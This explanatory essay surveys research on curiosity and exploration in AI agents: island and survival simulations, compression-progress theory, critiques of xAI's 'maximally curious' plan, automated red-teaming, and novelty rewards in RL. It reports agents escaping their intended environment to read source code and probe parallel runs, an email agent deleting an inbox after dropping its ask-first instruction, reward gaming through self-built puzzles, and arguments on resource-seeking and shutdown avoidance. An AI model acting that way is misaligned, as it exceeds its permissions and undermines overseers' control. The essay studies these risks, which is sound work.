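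Others point out that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. But developers normally train a model before deploying it, so these changes cannot help it respond to something it saw a moment ago. Methods that keep updating a model during use would partly remove this limitation.

### What this would mean for risk

Amayuelas and colleagues' view matters for safety, though they say almost nothing about the subject. If they are right, the argument that open-ended agents will become increasingly hard to predict applies mainly to systems that don't exist yet. An agent that places no value on information has no reason to try a dangerous action just to see what happens.

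An agent without a world model has one less motive to run dangerous experiments, but it could still run them by chance. Over millions of runs, an agent that varies its actions at random will sometimes try something destructive without having predicted the result. In the example of the new material, the sampling agent might heat a sample until it explodes because that experiment came up next. The curious agent would at least have predicted the outcome first.

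An incurious agent can also do harm by failing to investigate. If it assumes that a command works the same way on an unfamiliar computer as on the ones it knows, it might delete files that a quick check would have shown to be important. This isn't an exploration accident, because the agent wasn't trying to learn anything.

### Agents that act before they look

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure premature exploitation, which means acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment. An agent may confidently follow a plan based on poor information, or may misunderstand what a tool or button does there and make repeated errors as a result.

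To measure exploration separately from success at tasks, they list checkpoints for each environment, such as places an agent can reach, important objects and things it can do with them. The score is the share that an agent discovers:

coverage = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints

Ye and colleagues placed models in three text-based worlds, which involved household chores, science experiments and crafting items from hidden recipes. Instead of a task, the models got a prompt to explore freely and gather useful information, with up to 100 steps to do so. Each model's score was the percentage of checkpoints it found, so finding 7 of 20 scored 35%.

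The researchers then tested whether the exploration had been useful by giving what each model had learned to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and comparing its success at tasks with and without this help.

| Model that explored | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
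| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training that rewarded only completed tasks made both Qwen models explore less. Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 37 to 63 steps, depending on the world, before this training and 7 to 12 steps after it. The small models' findings were also slightly harmful on average, probably because incomplete notes are misleading.

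In the last row, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, found nearly nine tenths of the checkpoints, so it is hard to claim that language models in general explore badly. Stronger models seem instead to have the problem that they often don't explore unless something prompts them to, as in the tool tests by Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues. Ye and colleagues told their models to explore and gave them no other task, so their results show how well a model can explore when asked, but not whether it would do so in the middle of a job.

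Coverage also doesn't test curiosity as Amayuelas and colleagues define it. People write the list of checkpoints, and an agent could find them all by methodically opening every cupboard, without making a prediction.

### Training agents to explore

Ye and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to explore. They used a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts from the same starting point and the training strengthens whatever it did in the better ones. The method compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

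advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / spread of the group's scores

Normally the score depends on completing a task. The researchers added attempts with no task, scored by coverage, at a ratio of one for every five task attempts. They also tried having the trained agent explore first and write a summary of what it found, then giving it the task with that summary in its prompt.

| Model and training | Success when starting the task at once | Success after exploring first |
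|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The gains are modest but appear for both models. Agents with exploration training did better even when they started the task immediately, and the failed attempts suggest why. In those attempts, agents with task-only training repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. With exploration training, repetition fell to 24.9% and recovery rose to 20.1%. These agents also did better when the researchers moved objects around the simulated house and changed what some actions required. But exploring for only ten steps still made results worse when another model had to use the findings.

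The method needs a list of checkpoints, which researchers can make for a simulation but usually not for a place nobody has examined. The coverage reward also has no penalty for damage, so an agent gets as much reward for a discovery that breaks something as for a harmless one. That doesn't matter in a text game, but it would in a company's computer system.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The most detailed evidence against the view that agents aren't curious comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen separate agents on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. Each agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers named each agent Eko and gave it a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

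The island has hills and platforms, twelve cubes, one rock and one ring. The agents saw it only as text listing the position and shape of everything. Every hour, the researchers restored the island to its starting state and cleared each agent's context. Only the agent's own files survived, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

A session began with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. A separate file described the agent's character with lines such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily."

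The agents built towers, arranged cubes into letters and pictures, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, which required improvising steps from cubes or the rock. The agents' activities also diverged. Agent 12 never climbed onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures, with a new one in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

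Some agents checked their own claims. Agent 10 recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, although one throw needs about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and then completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

### How much came from the model and how much from the prompt

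The other models did less. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so some of the difference may come from that software. Among Anthropic's models, an AI judge gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play, such as make-believe and inventing rules.

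To see how much the curiosity prompt mattered, the researchers ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the character file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which is good evidence that the words "naturally curious" did not produce the behaviour. But the agents still had the original memory files, whose instructions suggest marking unproven ideas as hypotheses and noting what would confirm or refute them. Reading those instructions at the start of every session gives an agent a strong hint to run experiments.

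The agents also needed outside help to stay active. Before the researchers introduced hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The agents also did not always learn from new activities. Agent 9 spent its last fifteen hours laying out a different figure each hour, including stars, a sundial and several constellations. A novelty measure would reward each figure, though the agent learned little about how the island works from making them.

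### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then compared the experienced agents with thirteen new ones that were identical except for their empty memory files. Each agent had one hour for each of four tasks:

- **Building many towers of five cubes.** Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, against two of the 13 new ones. The best experienced agent built 16 and the best new one built 6.
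- **Putting objects on the Spire.** The experienced agents managed 10.3 on average and the new ones 3.5.
- **Throwing a cube onto the Spire from the ground.** Three experienced agents failed, as did more than half of the new ones.
- **Building the tallest tower.** The two groups did about equally well, although two experienced agents did worse than every new one.

Both groups used the same language model, so the agents' notes must explain the differences. The researchers confirmed this by editing three agents' files and running each version five times per task. An agent needs extra cubes to build more than two five-cube towers, and it can get them by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from Agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same.

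Notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had written, falsely, that placing cubes on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. Deleting this note made the agent's towers taller. Agent 12 had marked the claim that jumping was useless for climbing as "verified" and advised itself not to waste time trying, though other agents climbed by jumping throughout the experiment. A mistaken note like this is especially harmful because an agent that follows it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

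One episode reported by Cloos and colleagues looks much like the curious agent's work on the new material, although they did not set out to test the five requirements. Agent 1 threw a cube straight up while jumping. It had predicted a peak of about 26 units, but the cube reached 32.24. The agent suggested that a thrown object picks up some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should peak lower than one made from standing, whereas the higher release point alone would make it peak higher. The agent predicted a lower peak and measured 16.27, compared with 19.55 from standing. It saved the rule and, after a later reset, used it to plan another experiment, in which it predicted a peak of 54 and measured 62.03.

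In this episode, the agent made predictions about its world, chose an informative test, revised its beliefs and kept the result. Its memory edits come close to the retention test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose. Yet Eko has no separate component that scores predictions, so someone judging only its visible design would probably conclude that it isn't curious. The language model seems to have scored the predictions in its written reasoning, which a diagram of the system's parts would not show.

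Cloos and colleagues chose this episode as a good example, and the agents were not always so careful. One concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. Nobody has tested whether the agents generally prefer informative actions to equally useful ones, so it remains unproven that they meet the requirement of acting in order to learn. But the study makes it hard to argue that current agents only sample at random.

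### A hidden technique and a lost ring

The jumping throw also matters for safety, because the island's designers did not know it was possible. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex wrote the code for the world and, without being asked, made thrown objects inherit 35% of the thrower's velocity. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect and recorded it. When the researchers deleted this discovery from Agent 1's notes, the time the agent needed to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

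The surprise was harmless here. But designers who want to make an environment safe to explore usually start by listing what an agent can do there, and this list was incomplete even for a small world with six commands. An agent that explores thoroughly will probably find whatever they left off. As AI tools write more software, people may know less about what their own systems allow.

Agent 9 lost the island's only ring in a more familiar kind of accident. In its fifth hour, it decided to find out how the ring behaved when thrown. A gentle throw sent the ring a few metres, but a harder one sent it over the edge of the island into the sea, where fallen objects are lost until the next reset. The agent built a heart out of cubes as a memorial.

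This was a trivial exploration accident. The agent had taken the sensible precaution of starting with a gentle throw, but it could learn little from one safe result about where a harder throw would land. The researchers restored the ring with a reset within the hour, and the agent later used it as a basketball hoop.

The experiment can't show whether the agents would take more care in a world without resets. At least one of them knew that losses were temporary, which makes throwing things around reasonable. In its 22nd hour, Agent 1 wrote that everything would reset in the next session.

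The agents' behavior before Cloos and colleagues isolated them is more worrying. In early runs without a sandbox, agents read the source code that defined the island, and some found parallel runs by chance and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names and layout of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment, and wrote notes about what it was testing. The researchers had meant the agents to explore the island, but to an agent, the computer running the island is also something to explore. The researchers then cut off access to everything except the simulated world. They also warn that play could weaken human oversight, and recommend extra monitoring and environments built for safe exploration.

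### When creativity crowds out survival

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a harsher world than that of the island agents, who could not starve and whose neglect had no lasting consequences. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. Each begins with 50 units of energy, loses one per step, regains energy from food, and dies when it has none left. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, but agents can spend energy to create offspring, so a population can outlast its members. They can also leave written notes on the grid for others to read and change.

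The agents used the same fairly small model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared three system prompts. One gave only the physical rules, one added minimal guidance, and one explicitly encouraged creativity and innovation. They ran the agents five times with each prompt, for up to 3,000 steps each time.

| Motivation in the prompt | Average steps the population lasted | Average notes written per agent |
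|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Minimal | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Creative | 108 | 9.62 |

Agents given no motivation still survived, cooperated and wrote, so even this modest model did not need encouragement to be active. But they produced less than half as many notes as agents given minimal guidance. The two populations lasted about equally long, though there were few runs.

Agents given the creative prompt wrote the most, but their populations lasted barely longer than a single agent's maximum lifespan because they neglected to gather food and hardly ever reproduced. Their notes were not noticeably more original. An AI judge rated 0.19% of them as highly novel, compared with 0.21% under minimal guidance. The finding comes from one model and one wording of the prompt, and a stronger model might have gathered enough food to survive longer.

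The damage in the creative condition came from neglecting routine work. Each agent had one action per step, so trying something new took time away from getting food. No agent had to try anything dangerous for this to happen, and a filter on dangerous actions would not have caught it, since an action like writing a note is harmless.

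## The case that curiosity could make AI safer

Despite failures like the one in TerraLingua, some people expect curiosity to make AI safer, for two reasons. The first is that a machine whose main goal is to learn would value people, because people are interesting. The second is that a program that looks for new situations can find a system's faults before its users do. The first reason is a prediction about machines far more capable than people, so for now only arguments support it. For the second, researchers have already measured how well such programs find faults.

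### Compression progress as a goal

The most precise account of a curious machine's goal is Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress. A compressor is a program that stores data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities in it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats scientific understanding as compression. For example, a long record of falling apples takes many bits to store as raw measurements, but someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can store the law once, plus each measurement's small deviation from it.

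Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that compressor p needs to store it. When learning turns an old compressor into a new one, the agent's intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved:

r = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

The formula tests both compressors on the same data, so the agent gets no reward just for collecting more. Like other rewards for learning progress, this one is zero for television static and for anything the agent has already mastered. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to the extent that an observer can compress it, and interesting only while the observer is still getting better at compressing it.

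In interviews, Schmidhuber has said that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least as long as they don't fully understand them. The qualification follows from his formula, which gives a machine no reward for studying people once its compressor stops getting better at compressing data about them. He also does not seem to regard curiosity as a guarantee of safety. He has said that users will give self-improving machines many conflicting goals, and that the machines that survive will define in hindsight what is moral.

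The 2008 paper recommends curiosity because it should help an agent learn when outside rewards are rare. It expressly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and might "kill the cat". Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, want to identify in advance which tasks and data hold potential for progress. They call this a bottleneck on the way to self-improving AI. These are reasons to expect a curious machine to be capable, but they don't establish whether it would be safe.

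### Musk's maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to make its models "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He said an AI that was trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* reports his view that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

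Musk also argued against the alternative of programming morality into an AI, because the company would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a model trained to be good might flip into the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi. The idea is that a model with a clear picture of the good character needs only a small change to play the bad one.

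Musk still held this view in October 2026, when he spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders*. According to *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited translation on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he said that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a society spread over several planets would give it far more to study than a dead universe.

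He put at least as much weight on truthfulness. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL reconciles the two by killing the crew. Musk concluded that nobody should force an AI to lie. That may be good advice, but it has little to do with curiosity, since a company could train a model to be honest without making it curious.

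Musk also told Isaacson that people could not give orders to an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. He expected it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by setting a boundary and otherwise leaving them alone. The comparison is less reassuring than he seems to intend, because reserves exist only where some people care whether chimpanzees survive, and scientists have also kept chimpanzees in laboratory cages out of curiosity.

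### Feeding the drive with artificial puzzles

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit in 2009. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that such an AI could achieve much larger gains by building devices that encrypt a very regular stream of data and later reveal the key.

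Suppose a box starts with a million ones, scrambles them with a random 128-bit key and prints the result. A compressor without the key can't find any pattern in the output, so it needs a million bits to store it. Then the box prints the key. The compressor can now replace the whole stream with a short program, say 1,000 bits long, that writes a million ones and scrambles them with the key. The program and key together take 1,128 bits. The table uses invented numbers to compare this with two other things the agent might watch.

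| What the agent watches | Bits to store it at first | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Falling objects, until it works out the law of gravity | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| The box, until it prints its key | 1,000,128 | 1,128 | 999,000 |

The agent gets more than twice as much reward for learning about the box as for learning the law of gravity, although all it has learned is how the box works and the random number used as its key. It also gets the reward for the law only once, whereas the box can switch to a new key and the agent can be rewarded for learning that too. Rewarding learning progress was meant to solve the noisy television problem, but it doesn't help here because the box's output does contain a hidden pattern.

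An ideal compressor, which always found the shortest program for any data, would get no reward from the box, because it would have used the 1,128-bit program from the start, before the box printed the key. But it would get no reward from any other data either, since it would already have the shortest description of everything it saw. Compression progress only works as a reward for a machine with limited computing power, and such a machine can't work out the key. Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so that halving the time is worth one bit. This hardly changes the result, since even if unscrambling the stream took 16 million steps, it would add only about 24 bits.

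A stricter definition of curiosity doesn't exclude the box either. Amayuelas and colleagues require a curious agent to predict its environment rather than its own outputs, but a box the agent has built is part of its environment. They also describe PowerPlay, a later extension of Schmidhuber's framework in which the agent invents its own environments to make compression progress. Such an agent would be well placed to build these boxes.

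Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of the best ways to satisfy a goal, likes them, and assumes the machine will choose one. But the machine searches more options, some of which satisfy the goal better and are useless or harmful to people. The designer is unlikely to think of these because people tend to look for options they would want.

The objection is about a machine that maximises one measure of learning and nothing else, and it leaves open whether learning is valuable. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) drew a milder conclusion, that some things count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition but don't interest people. Schmidhuber's framework also allows for an ordinary task reward, so a designer could penalise the machine for building boxes. Yudkowsky would expect a capable machine to find something similar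 that the penalty didn't cover.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the machine can plan. The curious agents in the maze got stuck at a television that researchers had put there, and building a box is much harder than finding one. A machine that could build one might also endanger people it had no interest in. Yudkowsky argues in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For example, a machine whose goal was to get more puzzles would have reason to acquire more computers and electricity to run them.

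### Whether people are the most interesting use of the world

Yudkowsky's machine loses interest in people, but the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that people could fare badly even if it stayed interested. He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely benefit from that curiosity.

He gives several reasons why an interest in people might not lead an AI to treat them well. It might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest once it had learned enough, as scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats, seen what happened, and gone back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Or it might be most curious about something people don't value about themselves, and grow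 fingers in vats if fingerprints turned out to be the hardest part of a person to predict.

Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it, since an AI might learn more by scanning everyone and running simulations. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a very efficient way to produce truths.

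The most damaging objection to Musk's argument seems to be that a powerful AI would be choosing among everything it could make from the same matter and energy, including new kinds of minds. Musk compares humanity with barren planets, and humanity may well win that comparison. But for curiosity to keep people safe, the AI would have to find a free human society more interesting than all the alternatives, and continue to find it so.

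Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious in the intended sense. A developer can reward behaviour that looks curious, but different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. One AI might explore jungles and distant moons because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Given enough power, it might empty the solar system so that there was nothing left to learn. Another might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because new people would make the world more complicated.

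Alexander adds that random noise is more complex than people, so a machine that measured interest by complexity might replace people with noise. Compression progress avoids this problem, because noise earns no reward. But he expects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied extremely well by something dull, and the encrypting box is an example.

If Musk made curiosity an AI's basic goal, he might also have no way to undo that choice. If he instead built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if things went wrong. Alexander shares Musk's dislike of giving an AI one group's current morality, but points out that choosing curiosity is still choosing the AI's goal.

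Alexander saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect in 2023, but there is more now. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This makes Musk's worry about models flipping look better founded. But Alexander's reply still applies. If a good model can flip into a bad one, a curious model could presumably flip into one that prefers moon dust to people.

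Musk's plan looks more promising if "interesting" has its ordinary human meaning. A language model has learned something about that meaning from human writing, and most people would find a free society more interesting than a tank of test subjects. But the protection then comes mainly from human values the model has learned, and a developer could aim at those values directly. Alexander suggests something similar for the longer term, starting from the concept of morality that language models learn from human literature.

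The remaining part of the first claim is fairly weak. Curiosity gives a machine some reason not to destroy people before it has studied them, but no reason to treat them kindly during the study or to keep them alive afterwards.

### Searching for a system's faults

Musk has proposed outside testing in addition to curiosity. According to 虎嗅网, he told Isaacson that leading AI companies should give their main competitors full access to each new model a week before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. If one found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the developer would have to delay the release and fix the problem.

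Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. People can do it by hand, but they are slow and tend to repeat what has worked before. A program that searches only for the most effective attack has a similar weakness. Once it finds one that works, it keeps producing small variations on it, and the developer learns about only one fault. Testers want to find many different faults, so variety in the attacks is valuable in itself.

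Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, took their solution from the branch of evolutionary search that grew out of novelty search. The program keeps an archive in the form of a grid. One side of the grid lists kinds of harm, such as fraud, and the other lists styles of approach, such as role play. Each cell holds the most effective test found so far for that combination. The program then repeats four steps:

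1. It picks a stored test and a cell to aim for.
2. A language model rewrites the test to fit that cell.
3. The model under examination responds to the new test.
4. A judge model compares this response with the one that the cell's current test produced, and the program keeps whichever test exposed the worse failure.

A new test competes only with others in its own cell, so one very effective method can't crowd out the rest. The program also discards tests that are too similar to the ones they came from.

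The resulting tests succeeded more than 90% of the time against each model the researchers examined, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They then trained a small Llama 2 model to respond safely to the tests and ran the search again from the beginning. The success rate fell from 92% to 39%, a large improvement, but the second search still found many faults.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning instead of a grid. They trained one language model to write tests for another. In outline, its reward was

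reward = harmfulness of the response + novelty of the test's wording + novelty of its meaning

with a weight on each part. The program measures both kinds of novelty by comparing a test with the earlier ones. The first looks for shared phrases, and the second compares embeddings, so the testing model can't earn much by putting an old idea into new words. As with visit counts, a test is worth less each time the model repeats it.

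Searching with a reward for variety covered a wider range of tests than earlier reinforcement-learning methods and was at least as effective. It also found 196 tests that drew toxic responses from a Llama 2 model whose developers had trained it extensively to avoid them. Both results are from 2024 and concern models that are now old, so the success rates are poor evidence about current models. The advantage of rewarding variety is more likely to hold.

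*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) later extended the grid method by letting each cell hold many tests instead of one. Against one small model, it produced 10,418 different tests, compared with 100 for the original method. Much of that difference comes from the design, because the original grid had 100 cells and could hold only one test in each. The gain in effectiveness was much smaller. Across twelve models, the new method succeeded 81.1% of the time on average, 3.9 percentage points more than a strong competing method.

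Curious agents can also find faults without being told to look for them, as Cloos and colleagues' island agents did with the jumping throw and the unprotected files outside the island. This is useful in a test environment because somebody is watching and can act on what the agents find.

### What a search for faults can miss

Like novelty search, a grid only covers the differences its designers thought to include. A grid that varies the topic and style of a single message is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only after hours of work. Sheth and colleagues describe such a fault in OpenClaw, an AI agent that was managing a user's email and had been told to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened the record and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. A search could look for such faults, but only if somebody first made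 session length one of the things it varies.

The judge can miss failures too. A toxic reply is fairly easy to detect, but a subtle error in a long piece of research is much harder. A search that rewards novelty also gives the judge many unusual cases, where its verdicts are likely to be least reliable.

Even a more thorough search can't guarantee that an AI will behave well once it becomes more capable. In MIRI's transcript of his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky compares the more capable AI to a second barrel of balls. Tests on balls from the first barrel give no guarantee about those in the second. An AI may behave well during testing because it can't yet carry out, or even think of, the harmful options. Developers would therefore need to repeat the search as the system gains abilities, especially if it is open-ended and, as Sheth and colleagues warn, keeps producing new kinds of failure.

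The evidence for the second claim is nonetheless good. Rewarding variety helps testers find more kinds of faults, and developers can use the results to fix some of them. But this is weak evidence on whether an agent that seeks novelty is itself safe. In red teaming, the search program can usually only send messages to a model in a test, and people decide what to do with the results. These limits come from the people running the test, not from the program's curiosity. Hong and colleagues' testing model was rewarded for finding new ways to make another system misbehave. That is useful in a test, but a model with the same reward and access to real systems would be dangerous.

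## Does rewarding novelty in training lead models to game the reward?

Hong and colleagues rewarded a language model for novelty so that it would find more of another model's faults. Researchers now use similar rewards to train models on ordinary problems, mostly in mathematics. Optimists expect a model rewarded for novelty to try more approaches and solve more problems. People who worry about open-ended agents expect it to find easy ways to look different. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes within a single paper.

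### Why rewarding only correct answers narrows a model

In this kind of training, a program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and does not check the reasoning. GRPO, the method Ye and colleagues used, then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above their group's average.

Suppose a model has two methods that both solve a type of problem, but it uses one nine times as often as the other. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so training strengthens the common method nine times as often. The model then uses that method even more, and after enough rounds the rare one may disappear.

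In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to recommend a city to visit. After training on a quality score alone, one model chose Tokyo 97 times out of 100 and New York the other three times.

Reasoning can narrow in the same way. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on logic puzzles, then tested it on hard mathematics. They sorted its reasoning into steps such as calculating, checking, proposing a tentative idea and abandoning a failed approach. On the mathematics problems, the training made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and abandon failed approaches 80% less often. Its longest runs of uninterrupted work on one approach doubled in length. The model still solved more problems than it did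 before the training.

Narrowing matters most when a model gets many attempts, since 16 nearly identical attempts are hardly better than one. Researchers therefore report both the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt and the share it solves at least once in, say, 16 attempts.

### Paying for surprise

Many older exploration bonuses now have versions for language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists some that use random network distillation, text embeddings or the model's own uncertainty.

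Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), began with visit counts. They turned each answer into an embedding, sorted the embeddings into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same few cells, so the counts could hardly tell one line of reasoning from another. They switched to measuring how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it:

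B = −(1/T) × [log π(o₁) + log π(o₂) + … + log π(o_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and π(o₁) is the probability the model assigned to the first token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with 0.1 adds about 2.3. Amayuelas and colleagues would not call this curiosity, because it measures only the model's own text.

Dai and colleagues expected that a model could exploit an unlimited bonus by writing surprising but poor answers, so they capped it:

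total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the ordinary reward, α scales the surprise, ω is a weight that falls during training, and κ sets the cap. With κ = 3 and ω = 1, the bonus cannot exceed a third of the size of the ordinary reward. If a wrong answer scores −1, the bonus raises the most surprising wrong answer to −0.67 but leaves a confident one close to −1, so confident mistakes get the lowest reward.

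As a useful side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, this difference disappeared as training went on.

The bonus improved results only when its weight fell during training. The model averaged 48.2% on four sets of mathematics problems both without a bonus and with one kept at full strength throughout. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly, which raised the average to 50.6%.

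CDE also has a version for PPO, an older training method in which a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used the spread of the outputs as the bonus. If every output is 0.5 for an unfinished answer, the bonus is zero, but if they range from 0.1 to 0.9, the critic was probably trained on few similar answers. In a simplified mathematical setting, this spread estimates a visit-count bonus. With 16 outputs, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two outputs made almost no difference.

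### Paying for difference from other answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compare each answer with the others in its group. Their method, DIVER, has the model answer each problem eight times and measures difference in two ways:

text diversity = average of (1 − overlap) over the other seven answers

equation diversity = formulas found in no other answer / all formulas in this answer

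The overlap is a standard score, BLEU, for how many short word sequences two texts share. An answer with four formulas, one of which no other answer uses, has an equation diversity of 0.25. DIVER caps the bonus, reduces its weight during training and pays it only for correct answers:

total reward = r + λ × min(diversity, σ) if the answer is correct, and r if it is wrong

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keep a memory of the model's recent correct answers to each problem. The bonus depends on the closest match among those and the other answers in the group:

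bonus = 1 − (highest similarity to a stored answer) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Similarity compares embeddings and is 1 for texts with the same embedding. An answer earns 0.1 if its closest match has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.6 if the similarity is 0.4.

ExTra also adds the bonus at a different point, after GRPO has compared the answers to a problem. When all the answers to an easy problem are correct, they score the same, so the comparison gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. Adding the bonus afterwards still gives the less familiar solutions some encouragement. When every answer to a problem is wrong, ExTra restarts the model from a partial attempt in which it was relatively certain of each next token.

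One difficulty with all these measures is that they change as the model changes. Something that surprised the model last week may be routine now, so the bonus stops protecting it. Maniparambil and colleagues instead measured surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their answers ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so they averaged the surprise of only the 100 most surprising tokens. They then compared this score with those of other correct answers to the same problem:

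z = (score − average score) / spread of the scores, limited to between −2 and 2

total reward = r + 0.1 × z if the answer is correct, and r if it is wrong

The bonus restored much of the behavior that plain training had suppressed. The model abandoned failed approaches as often as it had before reinforcement learning, and it offered tentative ideas about 60% as often as before.

The table compares each method with similar training without the bonus, except that DIVER's last figure is a comparison with a rival exploration method.

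| Bonus | Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE (surprise) | Qwen3-4B | 48.2% → 50.6% | 41.9% → 48.5% (16 attempts, AIME 2024) |
| DIVER | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.7% → 43.1% | 43.3% → 50.0% (32 attempts, AIME 2025) |
| ExTra (novelty bonus only) | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1% → 51.1% | 66.4% → 70.6% (16 attempts, six tests) |
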